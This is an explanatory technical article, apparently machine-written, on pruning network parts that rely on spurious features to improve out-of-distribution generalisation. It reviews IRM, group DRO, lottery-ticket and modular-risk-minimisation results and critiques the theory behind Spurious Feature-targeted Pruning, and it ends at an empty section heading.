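# Pruning network components that rely on spurious features to improve out-of-distribution generalisation

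## Spurious features, distribution shift and pruning

A neural network that learns from labelled examples will use any property of the input that helps it predict the label. Some of these properties are spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but stop doing so when the data change. Others are invariant features, whose relation to the label stays the same wherever the data come from. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a model's accuracy on test data from a different distribution than its training data, and it tends to be poor when the model relies on spurious features.

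Pruning removes parts of a network, usually to save memory and computing time. Some researchers instead use it to remove the parts that carry spurious features and keep the parts that carry invariant ones. One such method, Spurious Feature-targeted Pruning (SFP), works during training by removing branches that respond to spurious features. This approach assumes that the two kinds of feature sit in separable parts of the network and that there is some way to tell those parts apart, and neither assumption is guaranteed to hold.

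### Camels, sand and coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs show cows in green pasture and camels in desert, so the network learns to classify the landscape instead of the animal and fails on a cow standing on a beach. *SFP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the reverse example, a camel in a green oasis. Here sand is the spurious feature and the animal's shape is the invariant one.

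Sand is a spurious feature for recognising camels if the correlation between them fails in photographs outside the training set. Within the training set the correlation is real, and a single pooled dataset gives no sign that it is unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require data from several environments (places, times or measuring conditions) and look at which correlations change between them. In their regression example, a cause X₁ has variance σ², which differs between environments, Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. A least-squares fit of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. A fit on both variables gives coefficients of 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂, so the coefficient of X₂ is about 0.91 when σ² is 10 and about 0.95 when σ² is 20. The second fit predicts better in both environments, but its coefficients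 change with the environment, and its error can grow without limit in an environment that sets X₂ to arbitrarily large values.

Colored MNIST applies the same idea to images. Arjovsky and colleagues took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no classifier could get above 75% accuracy from shape alone. They then coloured each digit red or green, with colour matching the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in a second, and 10% in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments but 17.1% on the test environment, far below chance. The same kind of network, given only grey images, reached 73.0% at test.

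### Why ordinary training takes the cue

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the parameters that minimise the average task loss over the training examples. The task loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This average does not depend on whether a cue predicts the label outside the training data, so if colour lowers the average more than shape does, the model gives colour more weight.

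Networks may also rely on spurious features because they are easier to learn. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that spurious cues are often simpler to detect than the object of interest, as a large green texture is simpler to detect than the outline of a cow, and that networks with more parameters than they need tend to settle on simple solutions. They don't report an experiment that isolates this effect.

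A training example is bias-aligned if its spurious feature matches its label in the usual way, like a camel on sand, and bias-conflicting if it doesn't, like a camel on grass. The SFP papers use different terms. *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) divides the training set into an "in-distribution" part, which contains the bias-aligned examples, and a far smaller "out-of-distribution" part, which contains the bias-conflicting ones. The 2023 version mostly calls the latter "out-domain". In these papers, "OOD generalisation" still has its usual meaning of performance under a changed distribution.

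### A two-feature example

In a simple example, a linear classifier separates two equally common classes using two cues, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label 85% of the time in both training and test. Colour agrees 90% of the time in training but only 50% at test, where it is uninformative. Each cue equals +1 or −1 depending on which class it indicates, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign of a·(shape) + b·(colour).

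Suppose also that the two cues err independently within each class. The weights that minimise average cross-entropy are then the log-odds that each cue is correct: a = ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 for shape and b = ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20 for colour. Since b is larger than a, the classifier always predicts the class indicated by colour, so it scores 90% in training and 50% at test. Setting b to zero leaves a classifier that follows shape and scores 85% in both training and test.

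| Weights kept | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy on bias-aligned examples | Accuracy on bias-conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.22 | 90% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Colour only | 0.33 | 90% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Shape only | 0.42 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Removing the colour weight raises accuracy by 35 points at test and lowers it by 5 points on data that resemble the training set. Pruning helps only if colour's agreement with the label falls below 85% at test. If they still agreed 88% of the time, the pruned classifier would be less accurate than the unpruned one.

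The last two columns show that high average accuracy can hide failure on a particular group. In training, the colour-follower averages 90% but gets every bias-conflicting example wrong. Much of the literature therefore reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst. Here, worst-group accuracy is 0% before pruning and 85% after.

Suppose an engineer prunes this classifier without knowing that colour is spurious. One standard rule is to delete the smaller weight, which here is the weight on shape. Another is to delete the weight whose removal raises the average training loss least. This also removes shape, because the loss is 0.33 with colour alone and 0.42 with shape alone. Both rules are untargeted pruning, which chooses what to remove by size or by effect on average loss, and both leave a classifier that relies on colour. Targeted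 pruning chooses what to remove by its link to spurious features. The distinction matters whenever the spurious cue is the stronger one in training.

The example favours pruning because colour has its own weight. If a network kept only the sum of the two cues in a single unit, deleting that unit would remove shape along with colour and reduce accuracy to chance.

### Methods that change the objective

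Most work on spurious features leaves the network whole and changes what training minimises. Three such methods keep turning up as comparisons for pruning.

- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for an internal representation on which one and the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment.
- V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), adds to the sum of the environments' losses a penalty β times their variance, so that β = 0 gives back ERM and a large β forces the losses towards equality.
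- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied to large networks, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average, and needs to know the group of every training example.

Besides labels, IRM and V-REx need the data split into environments, and group DRO needs it split into groups. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment and V-REx reached 68.7%, compared with 17.1% for ERM, although the V-REx paper reports that some results in its comparison came from tuning on the test set.

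### Waterbirds, CelebA and DomainBed

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land, the smallest group. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious cue. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

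With standard settings, ERM reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracies were only 60.0% and 41.1%. Group DRO under the same settings raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds and left it unchanged on CelebA. It had little effect there because a large network can fit every training example, which leaves almost no worst-group training loss to reduce. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights, group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

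The same penalty cut ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, while its average accuracy barely changed. A weight penalty isn't pruning, but both limit what a network can fit, and when a network trained to minimise average loss can't fit everything, its accuracy will fall first on the small groups. That is some reason to doubt that making a network smaller is enough by itself.

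DomainBed, introduced by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, is a broader test. It combines seven image datasets (Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet), each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. Each experiment trains a network on all but one domain and tests it on the one left out. After training 45,900 networks, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the specialised methods. On PACS, for instance, it averaged 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier result. Some of that lead over older papers comes from a larger network and data augmentation, so the finding partly reflects weak baselines. Still, V-REx, IRM and ERM were within 1.4 points of one another on each of the four DomainBed datasets that the V-REx paper tried.

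Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also insist that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. In the two-feature example, anyone who selects on held-out training data will pick the classifier that follows colour, because it scores 90% against the other's 85%. Selecting on test data would pick the other, better classifier, but it uses information that would be unavailable in a real deployment. DomainBed offers both rules, along with a third that holds out each training domain in turn, and it labels selection on the test domain an oracle. Anyone pruning a network faces the same choice of rule when deciding how much to remove.

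### Kinds of pruning

A mask is a set of numbers, one for each removable part, that multiplies the network's weights or outputs. A zero switches a part off and a one leaves it unchanged. The remaining parts form a subnetwork. If θ stands for all the weights and m for a mask of zeros and ones, the subnetwork has weights m ⊙ θ, where ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. Sparsity is usually the fraction of weights that are exactly zero, though some papers report the fraction that remains instead.

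Pruning methods differ in the size of the parts they remove. Unstructured pruning removes single weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes a whole channel or filter in an image network, an attention head in a language model, or an entire layer. Wang and colleagues note that unstructured pruning hardly speeds a network up without special hardware, which is one reason why channels and filters became the usual target. When the aim is to remove spurious features, pruning single weights is more precise, but a channel is closer to the scale at which one could hope to find a feature such as "responds to sand".

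Removal can also be hard or soft. Hard removal permanently sets a part to zero. Soft removal uses a gate, which multiplies the output of a branch by a number that training can adjust, so the branch can shrink gradually and may recover. In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues get these gates from a squeeze-and-excitation module, a small side network that computes one multiplier per channel.

The timing of pruning also matters. The classic approach trains a network fully, prunes it, and often trains the remainder a little more. Optimal Brain Damage (1989) used second derivatives of the loss to choose which weights to remove, and later work removed the smallest weights. Pruning during training acts before the network has converged, so the remaining parts can still learn something else in place of the spurious cue. The drawback is that the method must evaluate branches while they are still changing.

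"Pruning" also covers operations that leave the network intact. Some methods prune the training data by deleting examples. PrunE, a method for graph neural networks, removes spurious edges from the input graph.

### Singular value decomposition

Some of the mathematics of targeted pruning uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix's action on vectors into simple pieces. Any matrix M equals UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and Σ holds non-negative numbers called singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. M maps each input direction to the matching output direction and scales it by the matching singular value. If the singular values are 5 and 0.1, M acts almost entirely through the first pair of directions, and deleting the second pair changes little. In SFP, the matrix measures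 how far directions in the data overlap with directions that the network's weights can respond to, and Wang and colleagues take a large singular value as a sign that a data feature matters to the network.

### Lottery tickets

The idea that a large network already contains a good subnetwork comes from work on compression. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposes that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from the same initial weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most as many training steps.

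To find such a "winning ticket", Frankle and Carbin train the network, remove the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again. Doing this once is called one-shot pruning. Repeating the cycle, with a fraction of the weights removed each time, takes more computing but finds smaller tickets. In a small network for MNIST, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. The advantage disappeared when Frankle and Carbin kept the ticket's structure but drew new random starting weights. They take this as evidence that the starting values matter as well as the structure.

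Some later work states the claim more strongly, and some qualifies it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, say that subnetworks can outperform the original network, but they also complain that the field lacks an agreed experimental setting. Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019), in *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, trained networks to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive, and found little difference between original and random starting weights until about 96% of the weights had been pruned. They also found that masks from one product category, such as books, kept some of their value when applied to another, such as electronics.

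That last experiment is related to spurious features, but it does not test OOD generalisation in the strict sense, which allows no training on the new distribution. Desai and colleagues retrained each transferred subnetwork on labelled reviews from the new category. The original hypothesis concerns test data that resemble the training data, where relying on colour works well. The bolder functional lottery ticket hypothesis is that even a heavily biased network contains a subnetwork that performs better when the cue changes.

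## Whether a biased network contains a subnetwork that generalises better

In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) proposed the functional lottery ticket hypothesis and tested it on images with planted spurious cues. They argue that even when a trained network relies on colour, it contains a subnetwork that recognises digits by shape, and that training the right subnetwork from the start produces a model that relies less on colour.

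Let w₀ be the random starting weights of a dense network. Under the hypothesis, there is a mask m such that the subnetwork, trained from m ⊙ w₀ on the training distribution, reaches higher OOD accuracy than the full network trained from w₀ for the same number of iterations. "Functional" refers to a chosen task, such as identifying the digit, on which the two are compared. Zhang and colleagues also expect the subnetwork to do about as well as the full network on data like the training set.

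This claim is stronger than Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis, which only requires a subnetwork to match the full network on an unchanged distribution. But it concerns only whether a good mask exists, so it would still be true if nobody could find the mask without unbiased data.

### Why sparsity might help

A linear example motivates the hypothesis. Each input has one invariant feature, which always equals the label (+1 or −1), and D spurious features. Each spurious feature agrees with the label more than half the time in training, independently of the others, but exactly half the time at test. When D is large, a classifier that gives equal weight to all the spurious features and ignores the invariant one is almost perfect in training, because a majority vote among many weak cues is rarely wrong, but it does no better than chance at test.

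Ordinary training may well produce this classifier. Suppose there are 100 spurious features and each agrees with the label 75% of the time. If the weights are equal and the weight vector has length 1, each weight is 0.1, and the classifier's average margin (how far its output falls on the correct side of zero) is 100 × 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 5. Using the invariant feature alone gives a margin of 1. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards large margins, so it tends to rely on the spurious features even though the invariant feature always matches the label. Zhang and colleagues show that a limit of two non-zero weights removes this advantage, and that the best classifier under the limit makes no errors in training or at test.

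The argument holds only if the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly and the spurious information is spread over many weak features. Neither condition held in the earlier two-feature example, where allowing only one non-zero weight would have kept the colour feature.

### Making a zero-or-one mask trainable

To search for subnetworks in a real network, Zhang and colleagues borrow a technique that Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber proposed in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). The difficulty is that gradient descent works by small adjustments, and a switch that is either 0 or 1 has no small adjustments. The technique therefore attaches a real number π, called a logit, to each weight and switches the weight on with probability sigmoid(π) = 1/(1 + e^(−π)). To draw a switch, it takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

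s = sigmoid((π + ln u − ln(1 − u)) / τ)

where τ is a small positive number called the temperature. The value s is above 0.5 with probability exactly sigmoid(π), and it gets closer to 0 or 1 as τ shrinks. Since all the randomness comes from u, s changes smoothly with π, and gradient descent can adjust π. This is the Gumbel-sigmoid trick.

For example, a weight with π = 2 is on in 88% of draws. If u is 0.05 and τ is 0.5, then s is about 0.13 and the weight is nearly off. The slope of s with respect to π is still about 0.23, so this draw can move π up or down. Some versions round s to 0 or 1 when computing the network's output and use the unrounded value only for the gradient. At the end, the search keeps the weights with π above 0 and removes the others.

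The weights stay frozen, and only the logits change. Other ways of training a mask include hard-concrete masks, which are also random, and continuous sparsification, which gradually hardens a soft mask without randomness. Both approximate a penalty on the number of weights that remain. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), a software library for this kind of search, implements both methods.

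### Three datasets with planted cues

FullColoredMNIST pairs each of the ten digits with one of ten colours, such as 2 with green and 4 with yellow. An environment's bias ratio is the fraction of images that follow this pairing; the rest get random colours. The two training environments have ratios of 1.0 and 0.9, and the test environment has a ratio of 0. A classifier that used only colour would therefore score about 10% in the test environment. Unlike the Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues, this dataset has no flipped labels, so shape is the better predictor even in training.

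Zhang and colleagues built ColoredObject by placing ten classes of objects from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, on ten plain coloured backgrounds, with ratios of 0.8 and 0.6 in training and 0 at test. SceneObject places ten classes of MSCOCO objects on ten kinds of real scenery, with ratios of 0.9 and 0.7 in training and 0 at test. Wang and colleagues later used datasets with the same names but set the training ratios of FullColoredMNIST to 0.8 and 0.6, so scores on that dataset can't be compared directly between the two papers.

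### Masks found with unbiased data

The early experiments in the 2021 paper use unbiased data to find the mask. On FullColoredMNIST, a network trained by ERM reached about 58% accuracy in the test environment. Zhang and colleagues split the test environment's images into two parts. On the first, they trained two masks over the frozen network, one to select a subnetwork for identifying digits and one to select a subnetwork for identifying colours. On the second, the digit subnetwork did better than the whole network.

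This is evidence that a biased network contains usable information about shape, but it's weaker than it looks because learning a mask is itself a kind of training. The search can switch each weight on or off and has a supply of unbiased, labelled images, so it might assemble a digit classifier that the original network never used as a unit. Running the same search on an untrained network would help to show whether the information was already in the biased network or came from the search. According to *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026), the wider evidence that networks divide into functional parts is mixed.

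To test the hypothesis itself, Zhang and colleagues took a mask found with unbiased images, which they call the "oracle", reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and trained this subnetwork only on the biased training environments. It beat the full network by a large margin in the test environment and matched it on data like the training set. The unbiased images influenced which weights were kept, but not their values.

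They also tried to rule out simpler explanations.

- Perhaps any smaller network would do, because it has less spare capacity to memorise exceptions to the colour rule. Random subnetworks with the oracle's overall sparsity, or with its sparsity in every layer, stayed below 60%. The oracle kept its lead at every level of sparsity they tried.
- Perhaps only the pattern of connections matters. With new random starting weights, the oracle subnetwork did no better than the full network.
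- Perhaps the mask just blocks particular pairings, such as green with 2. Zhang and colleagues reassigned the colours before retraining, and a subnetwork found without unbiased data lost only a little accuracy.

The result for random starting weights differs from that of Desai and colleagues, who found that starting weights mattered only at extreme sparsity. They removed 35% of the remaining weights in each of 20 rounds. When they moved masks between product categories, those from books or electronics lost 3–5% in accuracy at sparsities up to 90%, while masks from CDs did better than the new category's own tickets even beyond 99%. They could not explain the CDs result and said it might be a coincidence. Jordao, Corrêa de Araújo and colleagues (2023), in *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization*, similarly report that removing whole layers made image classifiers more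 robust to shifted test images. Neither group planted a misleading cue in its data, so the results show that a sparse structure can be useful on more than one distribution but don't show that it avoids spurious features.

Zhang and colleagues concede that comparing the oracle with ordinary training is unfair, since only the oracle's search used images from the test environment. They present the comparison as a demonstration that structure matters, then turn to a method that doesn't need those images.

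### Modular risk minimisation

That method is modular risk minimisation (MRM). It uses only the training data, in four steps:

1. Train the full network from w₀ by ERM, which gives weights w.
2. Freeze w and train the logits to minimise L(π) = CE(m ⊙ w) + α·Σπ, where CE is the average cross-entropy on the training data, m is a mask drawn from the current logits, and the sum runs over all of them.
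3. Fix the mask by keeping the weights with π > 0.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their values in w₀ and train them for as many steps as in step 1, with all other weights held at zero.

The penalty α·Σπ pushes every logit down at the same rate, whatever its weight does. A weight stays in the subnetwork if removing it would raise the training loss enough to offset the penalty. The objective has no term for colour, environments or invariance.

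MRM can, however, use other methods' invariance objectives by replacing the cross-entropy with the loss of IRM, V-REx or group DRO. Zhang and colleagues call these variants ModIRM, ModREx and ModDRO. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, first for the full network and then for the subnetwork. The last row is a full network trained by ERM on data with randomly assigned colours or scenes. This reference point differs from the oracle, whose weights are never trained on unbiased data.

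| Training loss | FullColoredMNIST | ColoredObject | SceneObject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 → 73.0 | 43.7 → 54.9 | 37.3 → 39.4 |
| IRM | 59.3 → 70.9 | 45.4 → 52.4 | 37.2 → 39.1 |
| V-REx | 75.6 → 82.1 | 47.2 → 55.5 | 38.8 → 41.0 |
| Group DRO | 78.3 → 85.5 | 52.0 → 55.2 | 36.3 → 39.1 |
| ERM on unbiased data | 99.0 | 72.4 | 56.5 |

The subnetwork does better in all twelve comparisons. On FullColoredMNIST, MRM nearly matches the oracle and closes a little over a third of the gap between ERM and training on unbiased data. On SceneObject, where the backgrounds are most realistic, the gains are only 2 to 3 points. This is about the same as the spread Zhang and colleagues report for single entries, such as ±2.7 for ERM, so these results provide little evidence on their own.

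The subnetworks also fit the training data better. On FullColoredMNIST the difference in training accuracy is small, 98.9% against 98.1%, but it may account for much of the gain. If the two training environments are equal in size and the random colours are uniform, only about 4.5% of the training images are bias-conflicting. If nearly all the training errors fall on those images, the full network gets about 42% of them wrong and the MRM subnetwork about 24%, close to their test error rates of 42% and 27%. This would suggest that MRM helps because the subnetwork learns more from the few bias-conflicting images in the training data.

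### When shape is the weaker predictor

It is a little surprising that MRM works, because its mask minimises the same average loss that led the full network to use colour. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success partly to their data, which they kept free of label noise so that the search could find the invariant feature. Without flipped labels, shape predicts the label perfectly, so a search for a small and accurate subnetwork should favour the weights that respond to shape.

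A follow-up, *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution* (Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian, 2022), learns the mask while training the network instead of afterwards. It adds two penalties to the training loss, both computed from the mask probabilities of the weights leaving each neuron. One is the square of the sum of these probabilities, which encourages each neuron to feed only a few neurons in the next layer. The other is the square root of the sum of their squares, which can push all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero together, removing the neuron. The aim is to keep the neurons used across several training environments.

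On Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time, Ashok and colleagues' method raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 35.2% to 38.2% under ERM and from 67.7% to 71.9% under IRM. A plain fully connected network gained about 3 points. On Rotated MNIST, where accuracy was already above 94%, the gains were 1 point or less. They call these results preliminary.

The 38.2% accuracy under ERM is still worse than guessing on a two-class task. Switching from ERM to IRM raised accuracy by more than 30 points, about ten times as much as the mask penalties did. This fits the two-feature example, where sparsity alone would not have corrected the reliance on colour.

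### The complaint about out-domain data

One of the two objections the SFP papers make to MRM is that it depends on data from outside the biased distribution. Wang and colleagues (2023) say that existing searches use MRM "with fully exposed out-domain data", which they consider unfair and unrealistic in practice.

This description is correct for the oracle, which the slides by Zhang and colleagues define as searching for the module with extra information about the test domain. But it is wrong for MRM, which learns its mask from the training data. MRM does benefit from any bias-conflicting examples in the training set, but SFP's training sets contain such examples too.

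A narrower version of the objection does hold. Zhang and colleagues report that MRM needs a suitable level of sparsity, which depends on the choice of α. Choosing α by accuracy in the test environment would bring the unbiased data back in, as would tuning any of the methods in DomainBed that way.

### Sparse weights and sparse features

The other, stronger objection is that MRM is untargeted. Wang and colleagues call such training "undirected", meaning that it treats bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples alike. They also cite the acknowledgement in the 2021 paper that weight sparsity is not exactly the same as feature sparsity.

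In the first layer of an ERM network, the colour mask covered more of the layer than the digit mask did. This helps MRM, because its penalty on active weights is then larger for colour than for shape, but the finding comes from one network and one dataset. Suppose that in another network colour needs 50 weights and shape needs 500. Dropping shape would reduce the penalty by ten times as much as dropping colour, and it would raise the loss only on the few bias-conflicting examples. With a large enough α, the search would keep colour, and the resulting subnetwork would be very sparse and completely reliant on the spurious feature.

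Counting the surviving weights would not reveal this, nor would it reveal weights that serve both features at once.

*Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets* makes a related criticism of lottery-ticket methods that look only for parameters important to the task. It proposes also identifying parameters that are sensitive to distribution shift and leaving them out. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), which searches for unbiased subnetworks in ordinarily trained models, adds a classifier that predicts the spurious feature. Wang and colleagues want to target spurious features without labels for them, so they use the task loss of each training example as a signal of whether those features dominate it.

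## Why biased data give spurious features the lower loss

Task loss can help identify spurious features only if a network trained on biased data reaches a lower loss on bias-aligned examples than on bias-conflicting ones. Wang and colleagues try to prove that it does by replacing the network with a linear model and deriving a formula for the difference between the two losses. In simple cases, the bias-aligned majority does get the lower loss, at least for part of training. But the formula fails several checks, some of them even when the model is linear, as the formula assumes.

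### Subspaces for the model and the data

Let the rows of X_id be the bias-aligned examples and the rows of X_ood the bias-conflicting examples. Both matrices have d columns, one per input value. The weight matrix W has m rows, each of which turns an input into one output.

The rows of a matrix span a subspace, which is the set of all vectors one can build by adding multiples of the rows. Wang and colleagues write R for the subspace spanned by the weight rows, S for that of the bias-aligned data and U for that of the bias-conflicting data. They describe each subspace by an orthonormal basis (a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that spans it), with E for R, F for S and G for U.

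The matrix EᵀF compares the model's directions with those of the bias-aligned data, and EᵀG does the same for the bias-conflicting data. Their singular values lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means the model's subspace contains a direction found in the data and 0 means the model cannot respond to that direction.

For example, suppose every photograph shows a camel and is described by three numbers, for camel shape, sand and grass. Bias-aligned photographs vary in shape and sand, so F consists of those two axes. Bias-conflicting photographs vary in shape and grass, so G consists of the shape and grass axes. A model with the single weight row (0.6, 0.8, 0) uses both shape and sand. Its EᵀF is (0.6, 0.8), with singular value 1, and its EᵀG is (0.6, 0), with singular value 0.6. For a model that uses only shape, with weights (1, 0, 0), both singular values are 1. The difference between the two values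 therefore reflects the model's reliance on sand.

This measure can be misleading when there is more than one weight row. Suppose one row puts a weight of 0.001 on shape and another puts a weight of 100 on sand. The rows span the shape–sand plane, so both singular values of EᵀF are 1, and they would still be 1 if the two weights were swapped. An orthonormal basis discards the size of the weights, so a large singular value shows only that the model can respond to a direction, not how strongly.

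According to Proposition 1, the SVD of these projections puts model substructures and data features into linear correspondence. Every matrix has an SVD, so some correspondence always exists. But a singular direction on the model's side usually mixes many channels, so the proposition doesn't establish that any one channel matches a feature such as sand.

### Splitting the gradient

The account assumes that some ideal weights W* fit every label exactly. The task loss at step t is then the squared distance between the outputs of the current weights and those of W*. For a model with one output and weight vector w, the gradient of the average loss is

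2(p_i C_i + p_o C_o)(w − w*)

where p_i and p_o are the proportions of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples, which add up to 1. C_i and C_o are the averages of xxᵀ over the inputs x in each group. Each group pulls on the weights in proportion to its size.

Wang and colleagues also split the weights themselves by group. They write w = Er, with r = p_i EᵀF a + p_o EᵀG b, where a and b are coordinates along the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting directions. Both brackets in the gradient are now sums weighted by p_i and p_o, so multiplying them out gives four kinds of term:

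- a p_i² term, in which bias-aligned examples correct the bias-aligned part of the weights
- a p_o² term, which does the same for the bias-conflicting examples
- two p_i p_o cross terms, in which each group corrects the other's part.

The 2022 version by Wang and colleagues keeps all four. The 2023 version keeps only two:

∂L/∂W = 2[p_i²(a − a*)Σ_EF² X_id + p_o²(b − b*)Σ_EG² X_ood]

where Σ_EF and Σ_EG contain the singular values of EᵀF and EᵀG. One has to read this as shorthand, because X_id and X_ood have different numbers of rows and nobody can add them.

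The cross terms are substantial. If p_i is 0.7 and p_o is 0.3, the coefficients are 0.49 for the bias-aligned term, 0.09 for the bias-conflicting term and 0.21 for each cross term. The two cross-term coefficients sum to 0.42, more than four times the coefficient of the bias-conflicting term, which the 2023 version retains.

The cross terms vanish if the parts of the two groups that the model responds to have no direction in common, because FᵀEEᵀG is then zero. In the camel example, the model would have to ignore shape, since shape is what the groups share. Dropping the cross terms therefore leaves out the way that learning about shape from one group helps with the other.

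The squared proportions are also partly a matter of notation. Since a can take any value, one could write a for p_i a and b for p_o b, which would leave the model unchanged and turn the squares into first powers.

### Propositions 2 and 3

Proposition 2 compares how fast training moves along the directions of the two groups:

|∂W/∂(a − a*) − ∂W/∂(b − b*)| ≈ 2(p_i²Σ_EF² − p_o²Σ_EG²)

In words, training that treats all examples alike moves faster along the directions of the larger group, and the difference in speed depends on the squares of the group proportions. The 2022 version has the same formula, so the cross terms have disappeared by this point there too.

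With a 70:30 mix, the formula gives 2(0.49 × 1 − 0.09 × 0.36) ≈ 0.92 for the camel model that uses shape and sand, and 2(0.49 − 0.09) = 0.80 for the one that uses shape alone. A model that doesn't rely on sand therefore still shows most of the difference, because bias-aligned photographs contain shape as well as sand. Wang and colleagues, however, label the whole projection of the bias-aligned data "spurious".

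Proposition 3 turns the difference in speed into a difference in loss:

L_ood − L_id ≈ (p_i² − p_o²)(1 − Σ_FG) + ε > 0

Here L_ood and L_id are the losses on bias-conflicting and bias-aligned examples. Σ_FG contains the singular values of FᵀG, which compares the two groups of data, and ε is a term left over from the random initial weights. The gap between the losses should grow as the majority gets larger and as the two groups have less in common. With a single singular value σ = 0.5 and ε = 0, a 70:30 mix gives a gap of (0.49 − 0.09) × 0.5 = 0.20.

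Because p_i + p_o = 1, the first factor, p_i² − p_o² = (p_i − p_o)(p_i + p_o), equals p_i − p_o. The predicted gap is therefore (p_i − p_o)(1 − σ), which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 in the example.

According to Corollary 1, undirected training on highly biased data "can only lead to substructures with sub-optimal OOD generalization performance". The 2022 wording covered any training data with spurious features. Neither wording follows from Proposition 3, since a higher loss on one group doesn't prove that some other subnetwork would do better. The linear example that Zhang and colleagues used to motivate their hypothesis is also a counterexample to the 2022 wording, since limiting the number of non-zero weights worked there even though the limit applied equally to all examples.

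None of the three versions derives the loss gap in its main text. The 2023 preprint refers to an appendix for the proofs of the gradient split and Proposition 3, but it ends after the reference list without including one. The 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues links to an appendix on GitHub. Until the derivation is checked, checking the formula's consequences is a fair way to test it.

### What the overlap between groups measures

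The singular values of FᵀG are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces S and U. The first angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, the second is between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. A direction that lies in both subspaces gives an angle of zero, so its singular value is σ = 1.

An invariant feature that varies in both groups is often such a direction. In the camel example, F has the axes shape and sand and G has shape and grass, so the singular values of FᵀG are 1 for the shared shape direction and 0 for sand against grass. Proposition 3 subtracts this whole set of values from 1, yet the difference between two losses is one number. Someone has to choose which singular value to use:

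| Singular value used | σ | Predicted loss gap, 70:30 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Smallest | 0 | 0.40 |

The papers are unclear about which value to use. Their text specifies the smallest, while the algorithm in the 2022 version uses the largest and estimates it from the losses in each batch. With the largest value, the predicted gap is zero whenever the two groups share an invariant direction. This is a serious problem for the theory because targeted pruning is useful only when the groups share such a feature.

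Large datasets can make the predicted gap zero even when the groups share no single obvious direction. Wang and colleagues set the dimension of S to the number of bias-aligned examples and that of U to the number of bias-conflicting ones, which is possible only if neither group has more examples than there are input values. A colour image the size of an MNIST digit has 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 values, so a few thousand varied images can span nearly all of the input space. If both groups span the whole space, every singular value of FᵀG is 1 and the predicted gap is zero whichever singular value is used, however differently colour relates to the label in the two groups.

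The formula also predicts no gap when the groups are equal in size. That is right if bias-conflicting examples always have the opposite cue, because the cue then doesn't help predict the label. But in FullColoredMNIST, bias-conflicting digits get random colours. If half the digits follow the usual pairing and the other half get one of ten colours at random, colour still matches the label in 55% of images, compared with 10% by chance, so it would still help a network predict the label.

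### A model with two inputs

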